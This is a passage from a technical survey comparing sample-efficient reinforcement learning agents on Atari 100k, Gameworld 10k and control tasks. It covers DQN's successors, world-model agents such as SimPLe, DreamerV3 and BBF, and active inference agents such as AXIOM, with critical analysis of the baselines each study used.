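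DQN's first three layers were very similar, while its last two were highly specialised. Its early layers also resembled the VAE's, presumably because both networks have to detect edges and simple shapes. Their later layers differed because the VAE has to describe the image, while DQN has to estimate the value of each action. The early layers of the reward-maximising critic agent also closely resembled DQN's, but CKA between their last two layers was below 0.4. This figure is hard to interpret because CKA can underestimate the similarity between different types of layer.

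Of the two critic agents that always took the action they rated best, one solved the task and the other kept choosing "down", yet their features were very similar in most layers. They differed mainly in the layers that estimate uncertainty, which led Champion and colleagues to examine the forecasts for each action. The failed agent could process the images much as the successful one did, but its objective favoured the wrong action. The full agent's features were about as close to DQN's as those of the critic agent that also sampled its actions. Champion and colleagues conclude that the full agent's features were adequate and that it probably failed because of how it chose actions.

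## Atari with two hours of play: DQN's successors against world models

World models should help most when an agent has little experience to learn from. The usual test is Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. This amounts to 400,000 frames per game, or just under two hours of play, and is 1/500 of DQN's training in 2015. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), along with SimPLe, a world-model agent that appeared to learn far faster than any successor to DQN. Two replies soon argued that the DQN successor used for comparison had trained too little on the data it had.

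The 26 games are easier than Atari games as a whole because Kaiser and colleagues kept only those in which SimPLe or its main rival had scored better than random play within the budget. This excluded Montezuma's Revenge.

### Rainbow and SimPLe

The rival was Rainbow, which Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, built by making six additions to DQN. Three of them are Double DQN's target, prioritised replay and multi-step returns (over three steps). The other three change the network:

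- A dueling network estimates how good the state is and how much better or worse each action is than average, then adds the two. If the state is worth 10 and the raw action scores are 3 and 1, their mean is 2 and the Q-values are 11 and 9.
- A distributional output predicts probabilities for 51 possible returns between −10 and 10, spaced 0.4 apart, instead of a single average.
- Noisy layers add random noise to the weights, which replaces epsilon-greedy exploration. The network learns how much noise to keep, and can reduce it sooner in some states than in others.

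The distributional output also keeps the value estimates from diverging, since the mean of each distribution must lie between −10 and 10. Rainbow therefore can't represent values like the 23 that DQN predicted in Breakout.

Across 57 games, Rainbow matched DQN's best median score after 7 million frames. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), prioritised replay and multi-step returns contributed the most. But 7 million frames is more than 17 times what Atari 100k allows.

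SimPLe (short for simulated policy learning) trains its policy almost entirely inside a learned video model:

1. The agent plays 6,400 steps at random and records them.
2. A network learns to predict the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the action.
3. PPO trains the policy on at least 800,000 steps generated by this network.
4. The new policy plays another 6,400 steps of the real game, and the program adds them to the record.

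The program runs steps 2 to 4 fifteen times, taking 102,400 real steps and 15.2 million simulated ones, or about 150 simulated steps per real step.

Prediction errors build up when a model works from its own output, so each simulated run starts from a recorded state and lasts only 50 steps. An estimate of the final state's value accounts for later rewards. Runs of 100 steps gave slightly worse results. Kaiser and colleagues also had to make sure the network learned to predict small objects, such as the ball in Pong. Their network stops learning from any pixel whose colour it already predicts with more than 97% confidence, so moving objects dominate the training. The model also draws random bits for each frame. In Kung Fu Master, the screen looks the same each time the player has cleared it, but different opponents arrive next, and a model without randomness would blur them together.

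Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to reach SimPLe's score in more than half of the games, and more than ten times as many in Freeway. Kaiser and colleagues had spent considerable time tuning Rainbow for this comparison, but they tuned it for the best results after a million steps, ten times the budget. SimPLe's advantage shrank with more data, and by 500,000 steps SimPLe only matched ordinary PPO.

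### The replies: more updates from the same data

Standard Rainbow starts learning after 20,000 steps and then updates once every four steps, so a run of 100,000 steps includes only 20,000 updates. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) changed it to start after 1,600 steps and update at every step, for about 98,000 updates. They also lengthened the multi-step returns from three steps to 20. This data-efficient Rainbow matched SimPLe after 70,000 steps. By 100,000 steps, its median score was about 25% higher than SimPLe's, and it scored higher in 17 of the 26 games. It had trained on 3.2 million replayed transitions, about a fifth as many as SimPLe's simulated ones.

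Besides updating more often, the agent had a smaller network and a higher learning rate. But van Hasselt and colleagues tested the update frequency separately, and going back to one update every four steps hurt performance more than shortening the returns did. Results were also clearly worse when the agent updated a quarter as often with batches four times as large, even though it replayed just as many transitions. With five-step returns, the agent played much worse than with 20-step returns but comparably to SimPLe.

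The 17 wins were against the scores in the first version of Kaiser and colleagues' paper. They later improved SimPLe, and in the paper's final version, SimPLe and data-efficient Rainbow each score higher in 13 games.

Kielak's agent, in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020), made eight updates per step and also tied with the improved SimPLe, each winning 13 games. The table compares this agent with SimPLe and with the Rainbow that Kaiser and colleagues had tuned. The means are calculated from Kielak's normalised scores for each game.

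| | Rainbow, tuned by Kaiser and colleagues | SimPLe | Rainbow, 8 updates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of human score | 2.3% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Mean of human score | 11% | 37% | 29% |
| Freeway | 0.1 | 16.7 | 25 |
| Hero | 2,676 | 2,657 | 6,459 |
| Pong | −19.5 | 12.8 | 1.3 |
| Crazy Climber | 12,558 | 62,584 | 21,328 |

Rainbow's median score was twice SimPLe's. Rainbow also comfortably outscored SimPLe in Freeway, the game that had provided the strongest evidence for SimPLe. It finished within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. Kielak concluded that SimPLe's apparent efficiency came from its extra updates rather than its model.

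That conclusion goes a little too far. SimPLe has the higher mean, and its lead is large in Pong and Crazy Climber, so the model may well have helped in some games. Kielak had also shortened the exploration period and refreshed the target network more often, so the result is hard to attribute to the updates alone. The two replies do establish that Kaiser and colleagues' baseline was far too weak to support a general claim about world models.

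The same weakness affected a comparison without any world model. Episodic backward update, which replays whole episodes from end to start, had beaten DQN in 20 of 25 games after 10 million frames. When Kielak let DQN update at every step, episodic backward update beat it in only 14 of the 25.

### A replay memory as a model

Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected this result. A model takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. A replay memory does the same, but only for states and actions the agent has already tried. If a learned model reproduced every recorded transition perfectly and the agent queried it only for those states and actions, the updates would be identical to replay. An imperfect model used in this way should therefore do no better than replay, and it takes much more computation. Lin had already called past experience a model in 1992, and van Hasselt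 and colleagues used that idea in their 2019 paper to predict which agents should perform better.

A model can also make learning less stable, as the two-state example from the discussion of the deadly triad shows. In that example, A is worth *w* and B is worth 2*w*. Suppose each step now leads to A or B with equal probability, and the model has learned this correctly. The discounted value of the next state then averages 0.99 × 1.5*w* = 1.485*w*. An update for A pushes *w* up in proportion to 1.485 − 1 = 0.485, and an update for B pushes it down in proportion to 2 × (2 − 1.485) = 1.03.

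In a short record, 80% of the states might be A by chance. If the program draws states from the record and uses the model to predict the next ones, the upward push on *w* is 0.8 × 0.485 = 0.39 and the downward push is 0.2 × 1.03 = 0.21, so *w* grows without limit. With replay, the next states also come from the record, so about 80% of them are A and their average discounted value falls to 0.99 × 1.2*w* = 1.188*w*. The upward push is now 0.15 and the downward push 0.32, so *w* shrinks towards its correct value of 0. The model causes the divergence, even though it is accurate, because its predictions don't match the mix of states in the record.

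Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that uniform replay of whole episodes is stable, but only for linear estimates of how well the recorded behaviour performs. The proof doesn't cover Q-learning, which takes a maximum over actions. SimPLe was also stable enough in practice to learn well, so instability is more a risk than an explanation of its scores.

A learned model has an advantage over replay when the agent needs predictions about new situations, most obviously when it plans from the current state, which in a complex game is almost never in the replay memory. In a small maze with four rooms, an agent that searched ahead with its learned model needed fewer steps the deeper it searched. Model errors do less damage in this kind of planning because the agent uses the predictions only to choose an action. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries it and collects the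 data needed to correct the model.

Another case is backward planning, in which the model predicts which states could have led to the current one and the agent updates their values. A bad backward prediction changes the value of a state that may not exist, whereas a bad forward prediction changes the value of a real one. In the maze, the agent learned faster with backward planning than with forward planning, though replay worked about as well as backward planning early on and slightly better later.

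### World-model agents after SimPLe

The next world-model agents mostly stopped predicting whole images step by step. DreamerV2 (2020) and DreamerV3 (2023), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, compress each image into a code and predict later codes with a recurrent network. A policy network and a value network then learn from predicted sequences of codes, so the agent needs no search when it acts. As in SimPLe, the policy trains on generated experience, but generating a code takes much less computation than generating an image.

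EfficientZero (2021) also predicts codes, but it runs a tree search from the current state before each move, which is closer to how van Hasselt and colleagues recommended using a model. It was the first agent to reach human level on Atari 100k by the interquartile mean. A second version from 2024 extends the method to continuous actions.

DIAMOND (2024) went back to predicting images instead of compressed codes, on the idea that small visual details can matter a great deal for play. Its world model is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, which starts from noise and removes it in stages. The results on Pong, where the ball is a few pixels wide, fit this idea well. DIAMOND's published score is 20.4 out of 21, while DreamerV3's is −4.0. *JEDI* (2026), which builds on DIAMOND, returns to compressed codes but keeps the diffusion model.

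### SPR and BBF

On the value-based side, the most important step after data-efficient Rainbow was to borrow a piece of the world model. SPR, from *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), adds a prediction task to Rainbow. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out the method. An encoder turns the current screen into a code *z*, and a small network *h* predicts the codes of the next few screens from the actions taken:

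$$\hat z_{t+k+1} = h(\hat z_{t+k},\, a_{t+k})$$

A second encoder computes the real codes of those screens, and training makes the predictions point in the same direction as the real codes, as measured by cosine similarity (1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles). SPR uses this task only to give the Q-network better features. It never reconstructs an image, plans, or trains on predicted steps. Even without prediction, SPR beat the earlier best results as long as it kept data augmentation (training on slightly altered copies of each screen), so prediction was not the only reason for its success.

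In the resetting experiments of 2022, SPR reached an interquartile mean of 0.38 without resets, where 1 is human level. BBF, from Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, exceeded 1. It starts from SR-SPR, a version of SPR with resets, and replaces the three-layer convolutional network used since 2015 with one of 15 layers, each four times its usual width. The larger network needs several changes to training:

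- BBF makes eight updates per step, compared with DQN's one every four steps.
- Every 40,000 updates, it resets the last layers and moves the convolutional layers halfway towards random values.
- After each reset, multi-step returns shrink from ten steps to three over 10,000 updates. Long returns spread rewards quickly, and short ones give more accurate values later.
- Over the same period, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997. At 15 steps per second, the time it takes a reward to lose half its weight grows from about 1.5 seconds to 15.
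- A penalty pulls the weights towards 0.

When Schwarzer and colleagues widened SR-SPR's network without BBF's other changes, the agent's scores collapsed. BBF also needed a target network, which several earlier agents on this benchmark had dropped as unnecessary. Murphy ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, followed by the number of updates and the resets.

Removing SPR's prediction task from BBF lowered its score substantially. EfficientZero has a very similar task, which suggests that some of the benefit of learning a model comes from better features and doesn't require planning. "Model-free" is also a slightly odd label for BBF, since it trains a network to predict the results of its actions, even though it doesn't use the predictions.

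BBF scored about twice as high as SR-SPR and about the same as EfficientZero. The computing figures below are from Schwarzer and colleagues and are for one training run. The last column is the product of these figures, not adjusted for differences between graphics processors.

| Agent | Learned model | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | for features only | half a GPU and one CPU core's worth of control, 10 hours | 5 |
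| SR-SPR, 16 updates per step | for features only | a quarter of a GPU, 24 hours | 6 |
| EfficientZero | for search | 4 GPUs and 512 CPU cores, 8.5 hours | 34 |
| IRIS | for imagined training | half a GPU, one week | 84 |

(IRIS is a 2022 world-model agent that predicts image codes with a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. BBF scored higher.)

Schwarzer and colleagues then compared BBF with DQN on 55 games, in a harder set-up where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action. With two hours of play, BBF roughly matched DQN. They describe DQN's training as 256 hours in one place and as 500 times BBF's in another, which would be over 900 hours. By either figure, BBF learned from less than a hundredth of DQN's data, with no planning and no imagined experience. So a world-model agent from these years has to beat the 2015 DQN on sample efficiency by an enormous margin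 before the result is much evidence for the world model.

The 29 games outside the Atari 100k benchmark were much harder for BBF than the 26 in it. But its design choices helped at least as much on those 29 games, so Schwarzer and colleagues don't seem to have tuned it only to the benchmark.

### Who leads at small and large budgets

BBF is still the value-based agent to beat at 100,000 steps. The agent that Chen and colleagues presented in 2026 beat its interquartile mean only narrowly. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five BBF networks that learn separately and average their Q-values to compute targets. They made two updates per step to save computation:

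| Agent | Weights | Interquartile mean | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
| MeanQ-BBF (five networks) | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

The ensemble beat BBF in 15 of 26 games. It uses no target network because the average over its five networks changes slowly enough to keep the targets steady. This qualifies Schwarzer and colleagues' finding that large networks need a target network.

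This gain is small for eight times the computation. BBF scored 1.045 in Chen and colleagues' comparison with eight updates per step instead of two, about four times as many updates. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their ensemble to improve with more updates too, but they didn't have the computing resources to test this.

They didn't compare it with a world-model agent either, although they acknowledge the strong results of DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2. BBF and the first EfficientZero perform about the same, so neither value-based nor world-model agents have a clear lead at 100,000 steps. Value-based agents are clearly ahead if computing time is counted.

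With more data, DreamerV3 overtakes Rainbow. The table's 400,000-frame scores come from *NASDAQ* (2026), and its 10-million-frame scores come from *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026). The 400,000-frame Rainbow scores are for an enhanced version.

| Game | Rainbow, 400,000 frames | DreamerV3, 400,000 frames | Rainbow, 10 million | DreamerV3, 10 million |
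|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 728 | 1,118 | 1,220 | 4,838 |
| Amidar | 223 | 97 | 301 | 470 |
| Assault | 695 | 683 | 1,430 | 3,518 |
| Asterix | 924 | 1,062 | 2,699 | 7,319 |
| Bank Heist | 63 | 398 | 895 | 801 |
| Battle Zone | 12,422 | 20,300 | 20,209 | 22,599 |

SimPLe lost its advantage as the data grew, but DreamerV3 improves relative to Rainbow with more data in four of these six games. At 10 million frames, it also outscores the original DQN in all six, with more than six times DQN's score in Battle Zone.

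But Rainbow is a weak baseline at this budget, for the reason Kielak gave. Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF for a million steps (4 million frames) at two updates per step, and it matched the score Rainbow reaches after 20 million steps. A BBF trained for 10 million frames would probably score far higher than the Rainbow in the table, and might or might not match DreamerV3.

At DQN's full 200 million frames, it is even less clear whether world models or DQN's successors do better. DreamerV3 is still a common baseline at that length of training. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, compares against it on ten hard games. PQN and Rainbow, both value-based, exceed twice the human median score with about that many frames, but a strong result for one family is little evidence that it beats the other unless both had the same frames, settings and computing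 time.

### Strong agents with poor world models

An agent can score highly even if its world model is inaccurate. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, retrained five world-model agents on Pong and then froze each agent's model. They trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using that agent's own learning method, and tested it in the real game. If the model simulates Pong well, the new policy should play about as well as the old one.

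| Agent | Original policy in Pong | New policy in Pong | Atari 100k games where the new policy did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

The lowest possible score is −21, so STORM's new policy lost every point. When an independent player controlled the paddle inside the frozen models, balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, and in STORM's model the paddle sometimes did not respond to the controls.

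Lu and colleagues suggest that these models work mainly by supplying extra training data close to what the agent is currently doing. Data from the real game keeps correcting them, so they only need to be right about what the agent is about to try. This would make them more like a replay memory than a simulator. To test the idea, Lu and colleagues froze the models partway through training while the policy went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected, but Simulus didn't, so constant correction is only part of the explanation. They trained each agent just once, which makes the individual figures uncertain, but a drop in 93 of 104 tests is very unlikely to be luck.

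The small ball is again part of the trouble in Pong. Adding an extra penalty for errors in the pixels around the ball raised the scores of policies trained inside four of the five models by 6 to 12 points. The best of these policies, trained inside DIAMOND's model, averaged −1.0, close to an even game but far from the maximum of 21.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap on three simple control tasks, including a version of cart-pole. They gave each model a sequence of actions, had it predict the resulting codes without seeing any new images, and compared the predictions with the codes of the real images. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with its model, earned high rewards even when their predictions were poor after a few steps. But the test sequences came from random actions, so the models may be more accurate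 for the states their agents usually visit.

In a further experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the networks TD-MPC2 uses to estimate rewards, values and actions, and planned with its predictions alone. In two of the three tasks, the reward dropped sharply for agents that had learned from images. The learned values had been making up for the bad predictions. Such an agent may therefore owe much of its success to the kind of value learning DQN uses, so its win over DQN is poor evidence that it understands its environment better.

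### Joining Q-learning to a world model

If values are reliable and long predictions are not, an agent could learn its values from real experience and use the model only to look a short way ahead. *Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to simulated robot arms. Its agent, QWM, proposes several actions, predicts the result of each, and searches a small tree of further actions from those results. QWM trains its Q-function only on real steps, so the model's errors can't accumulate in the values.

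The score for each action averages two estimates, the ordinary Q-value and the value found by the search:

$$Q_{\text{search}}(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(Q(s,a) + r + \lambda V(s')\bigr)$$

Here λ discounts the predicted future. Suppose the Q-values of two ways to grip an object are 0.60 and 0.58, there is no immediate reward, and λ is 0.95. If the search assigns the predicted next states values of 0.50 and 0.80, the scores are 0.54 and 0.67, so the robot chooses the second grip, whereas Q-learning alone would have chosen the first. Keeping the Q-value in the score protects the agent from errors in the prediction, while letting the prediction correct a Q-value that is slightly off.

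Dong and colleagues report that QWM learned faster and performed better than strong earlier methods on two sets of manipulation tasks. Van Hasselt and colleagues' 2019 argument would predict this, since the model makes predictions about states that are not in the replay memory, and those predictions affect only the choice of action. But QWM's model had trained on demonstrations before the agent began to learn, and Atari 100k provides no demonstrations.

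NASDAQ, which adds learned dynamics to Q-learning, has had more modest results on Atari itself. On ten games (the nine from Alien to Chopper Command, plus Freeway), it outscored the enhanced Rainbow in five and lost in five. It also won five and lost five against DreamerV3.

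## Games in 10,000 steps and other recent tests of inference-based agents

Atari 100k gives an agent 100,000 steps per game. In 2025, active inference researchers introduced a benchmark that allows only 10,000, which is too few for DQN to be a useful baseline. After 10,000 steps, the 2015 agent would still choose about 99% of its actions at random, so beating it would show little more than that an agent plays better than chance.

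Recent active inference studies therefore need newer baselines, and several use them. If an agent beats BBF, for example, its lead can't come from weaknesses of the 2015 DQN that later agents fixed, such as too few updates per step. The lead may still come from knowledge that the agent's designers built in, which is the main question about an agent called AXIOM.

### How AXIOM models a game

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, present an active inference agent that treats the screen as a set of objects. It has no neural networks and no replay memory. Instead it uses four mixture models, which explain data by assigning each item to one of several clusters. The program processes each frame as follows:

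1. It represents every pixel by its colour and position, five numbers in all, and groups the pixels into up to 32 objects. Each object has an average colour, a centre, a width and a height.
2. It sorts the objects into types by colour and size. Two cars that look alike get the same type, so what the agent learns about one applies to the other.
3. It explains each object's movement with a linear rule, such as falling or moving left. All objects share one collection of up to 500 rules.
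4. It assigns the circumstances of the movement to one of up to 5,000 clusters. A cluster combines the object's type, position and speed, the type and distance of the nearest object, the agent's action, the reward, and the movement rule that applied.

The clusters in step 4 let the agent predict interactions. In Impact, a copy of Breakout, the ball falls in a straight line until it reaches the paddle and then rises in another. Each line has its own rule, and a cluster for a ball close to the paddle predicts the switch from one rule to the other.

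All four models start small, and the program adds a new cluster whenever no existing one explains an observation well enough. For interactions, the threshold is a log-likelihood of −10, so an event that scores −14 under its best cluster starts a new one. After missing one ball, the agent has a cluster that predicts a penalty at that spot.

Every 500 frames, the program tries to merge similar interaction clusters and keeps the merged version if the model predicts rewards and movements at least as well as before. When it merges the clusters for two misses at different points along the bottom edge, the new cluster also covers the points between them, so the agent expects a penalty wherever the ball gets past the paddle. A cluster based on one event is much like a transition in DQN's replay memory, and merging turns such records into general rules.

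To choose an action, the agent simulates 512 plans of 32 steps three times each, or about 49,000 simulated steps for every real one. It scores each plan by its predicted reward plus 0.1 times the expected information gain about the interaction clusters. It takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. The formula for expected free energy, as printed, would penalise information gain, as would the formula in the shape-sorting study. But the planning algorithm gives reward and information gain the same sign, and the agent's behaviour suggests that it seeks information.

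### The Gameworld 10k results

Heins and colleagues also created the benchmark, Gameworld 10k, with the help of a large language model. Its ten games resemble arcade classics. Bounce, for instance, is a version of Pong, and Cross of Freeway. The player has two to five actions, and each success earns 1 point while each failure loses 1. Each object is a simple shape in a single colour.

Each score below is the total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns are for versions of AXIOM with one part removed, and the bottom row is the sum of the scores for the ten games.

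| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no merging | AXIOM, no information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
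| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |
| Total | 712 | 15 | 21 | 371 | 849 |

In these figures, AXIOM scored below both baselines in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as both in every game. It beat both in six games and tied with one of them in Aviate and Jump. Its leads in Bounce and Impact are small compared with the variation between runs. Gold and Hunt, where the player can move freely in two dimensions, account for about 60% of its total lead over either baseline.

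BBF needed about 100,000 steps to reach the level in Hunt that AXIOM had reached after 10,000. DreamerV3 made no measurable progress in that game even after 100,000 steps. In Gold, both baselines improved but levelled off below AXIOM.

The scores include rewards from the learning period, so they can favour an agent that stops attempting the task. In Cross, the player must cross eight lanes of traffic and loses a point for each collision. The version of AXIOM without information gain had the best score, −7, because it stopped trying to cross after the first few collisions. An agent that never left the bottom of the screen would presumably score 0, higher than any agent in the table.

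AXIOM is small, but most of its computing time goes into planning:

| Agent | Parameters | Updating the model, per step | Planning, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | 0.3 to 1.6 million | 18 ms | 252 to 534 ms |
| BBF | 6.47 million | 135 ms | none |
| DreamerV3 | 420 million | 221 ms | 823 ms |

(DreamerV3 doesn't search when it acts, so its planning time presumably covers the experience it imagines for training.)

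The longer planning time is for 512 plans, the number Heins and colleagues used for the main results. At that setting, AXIOM takes about four times as long per step as BBF and would need about 92 minutes for 10,000 steps. The paper's appendix gives about 30 minutes for both agents, which fits BBF's step times but not AXIOM's. Using 64 plans would halve the time per step, and it made no significant difference to the scores in a small test with three runs per setting.

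### How far the assumptions about objects explain the result

The games closely match the assumptions built into AXIOM. Each object has one colour, as in AXIOM's description of objects. The objects follow continuous paths and interact only occasionally, mostly when they touch, which suits AXIOM's movement rules because they depend on each object's nearest neighbour. BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn from the pixels that objects exist, and 10,000 steps is very little data for that.

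The ablations support this explanation, although none of them removes the object representation. Without merging, AXIOM's total score falls by almost half, mostly because of Gold and Hunt, but it is still far higher than either baseline's score. So describing the screen as objects with simple movements seems to provide much of the advantage by itself. To test this directly, researchers could give BBF the same list of objects, or give AXIOM games with textured objects and backgrounds.

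Adding more knowledge of the games also helps. In another version, Heins and colleagues manually set the distance at which objects interact instead of letting the agent learn how distance matters. The total rose to 935, and scores rose by 50 points in Cross and 54 in Explode. They acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's assumptions, and that it would need to discover them from data to handle more complex games such as those on Atari.

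Information gain, the part of AXIOM's objective most characteristic of active inference, contributed little to its scores. The agent scored higher without it in eight of the ten games. Collisions are informative at first, so the full agent seeks them out and loses points. In Explode, information gain influenced the agent's choices for only a few hundred steps. The term did help in Bounce, and Heins and colleagues expect it to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find. AXIOM's lead is therefore much stronger evidence for planning with an object model than for the exploration that active inference adds.

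Some of the lead may also come from how the baselines were set up. AXIOM received full frames of 210 by 160 pixels, while BBF received frames of 84 by 84 and DreamerV3 96 by 96. If BBF also kept the greyscale input that is usual on Atari, it would have had trouble in Hunt, where the rewards and obstacles have the same shape. Schwarzer and colleagues designed BBF's resets and changing discount factor for runs ten times as long. Feigenbaum and colleagues count 39 million parameters for BBF, six times the figure given here, so the BBF tested here may have been a smaller version.

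Heins and colleagues also changed the colours or shapes of all the objects halfway through training. AXIOM handled new shapes well, but new colours often made it treat familiar objects as unknown types, so its scores dropped until it had relearned how those objects behaved. Neither change affected BBF, possibly because it had learned so little by then. Making AXIOM ignore colour prevented the drop in games such as Explode, where shape is enough to identify each object, and few neural-network agents would allow such a simple correction.

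All of these results come from AXIOM's designers, who also wrote the games. They have published the code for the agent and the games, so other researchers can run AXIOM on games its designers didn't choose.

### Planning on tasks with sparse rewards

The agent that Nuijten and de Vries tested on cart-pole swing-up and three other control tasks makes weaker assumptions than AXIOM. It learns a neural-network model and doesn't assume that the world consists of objects. It is uncertain only about the weights of each network's last layer, which makes the information gain easy to calculate. For the part of the model that predicts the next state, the gain is:

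$$\frac{d}{2}\ln\left(1 + \phi^{\top} S\, \phi\right)$$

Here φ is the network's description of a state and action, *S* is large in directions that the data don't cover, and *d* is the number of state dimensions. With one state dimension, a single feature equal to 1, and *S* starting at 1, the first visit is expected to yield 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit). After nine visits *S* is 0.1, and another visit is expected to yield only 0.05 nats.

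The agent adds this information gain to the reward at each step of a plan. A step at the goal is worth about 7 nats more than a step elsewhere. On the pendulum, unvisited states typically offered about 0.1 nats of information after the first episode. The information gain therefore guides the agent mainly when none of its simulated plans reaches the goal. In the shape-sorting study, by contrast, the information gain could outweigh the reward.

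The baselines were PETS, which plans with an ensemble of five networks, MBPO, which trains a policy on short simulated runs, and SAC, which is model-free. A second version of PETS received a bonus for visiting states on which its networks disagree. There was no DQN baseline, and the continuous actions would have ruled out a standard DQN. The table gives the share of steps spent at the goal in the tenth episode, averaged over ten runs:

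| Task | Nuijten and de Vries's agent | PETS | PETS with bonus | MBPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 23% | 0% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 21% | 0% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 3% | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 89% | 42% | 42% | 30% | 8% |

The ten episodes total 3,000 to 5,000 steps, and Nuijten and de Vries didn't expect a model-free agent to succeed with so few. SAC's low scores are therefore weak evidence, and DQN's would have been too. The agent also knows the reward function, whereas DQN and SAC have to learn which observations are good from the rewards they receive.

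The comparison with PETS is much more informative because PETS also plans with a learned model and had the same reward function. Nuijten and de Vries used the best weight for PETS's bonus on each task (10, 1, 0.1 and 0), but kept their own agent's settings the same throughout. Their agent still clearly beat PETS on the pendulum. On the acrobot, the difference was significant when measured by the share of steps at the goal, but not by the number of successful runs, which was the measure they had planned to use. They also reduced PETS's layers from 500 units to 64 to match their own networks, which may have weakened PETS.

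The agent needed its information terms on three of the four tasks. On cart-pole swing-up, it did equally well without them, so its lead over PETS on that task must come from other differences in the model or the planner.

Active inference agents still have to balance reward and exploration. Nuijten and de Vries show that multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on the agent's plans as dividing the information gain by ten. They have to choose the scale of the agent's preferences, just as the designers of PETS's bonus have to choose its weight. On the three tasks where they tested other scales, every run succeeded from a tenth of the chosen scale up to the full scale, so those tasks didn't require a precise choice. They expect the right scale to change on larger problems.

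The agent didn't suffer the collapse that is common with DQN on cart-pole. Over runs of 100 episodes, its share of steps at the goal rose from 83% in the tenth episode to 90% in the last ten. But when walls were close to the cart, neither the agent nor any baseline succeeded in any of six runs. The agent's model is smooth and can't represent the sudden stop when the cart hits a wall. AXIOM's movement rules can represent such a change, but only after AXIOM has identified the objects.

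### Active inference without a world model

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributional Active Inference* that active inference has not yet brought major practical gains to leading reinforcement learning methods, and that attempts to apply it have mostly rederived familiar ways of rewarding exploration. They suggest it could help more in model-free agents, which don't need to simulate the environment accurately.

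The DAIF agent learns the distribution of returns, as Rainbow does, but describes it by quantiles. The 90% quantile is the value that 90% of returns fall below. In training, the penalty is 0.9 for an estimate that is 1 too low and 0.1 for one that is 1 too high, so the estimate settles where only a tenth of the returns exceed it. DAIF also estimates how large its errors are likely to be for each state and action. Training gives less weight to errors where DAIF expects large ones, but also penalises uncertainty estimates that are too high.

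Akgül and colleagues derive this method from active inference, but DAIF has no explicit expected free energy and no separate information term. They compared it with four model-free agents on 19 continuous control tasks. One of these, DTD3, is a version of DAIF without the part derived from active inference. The table gives average ranks by final return, where 1 is best:

| Tasks | DAIF | DTD3 | DSAC | DRND | DrQ-v2 |
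|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with soft robots | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 | not tested |
| 7 with simulated bodies | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | not tested |
| 5 with simulated bodies, from images | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

DAIF took about 12% more computing time than DTD3. The ranks show how often DAIF performed better, but not by how much. Akgül and colleagues say it performs comparably to the best earlier methods where it doesn't improve on them.

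The comparison with DTD3 makes it possible to attribute DAIF's lead to the added component. This was not possible in the early cart-pole and car racing studies, where DQN differed from the active inference agent in several ways at once. It is less clear that the component should be called "active inference", since it could also be described as a way of handling uncertainty in distributional learning. DAIF also explored better with random noise in its actions than with an entropy term, which had been the most important part of Millidge's agent.

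Akgül and colleagues used a grid world to test when DAIF helps. The agent saw its position in two dimensions, but the rewards depended on a single combination of the two coordinates. As the distance to the goal grew, DAIF kept finding it, while an ordinary distributional agent and a model-based agent failed. When the task lacked this simpler structure, DAIF did about as well as the distributional agent.

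### A benchmark without a reinforcement learning baseline

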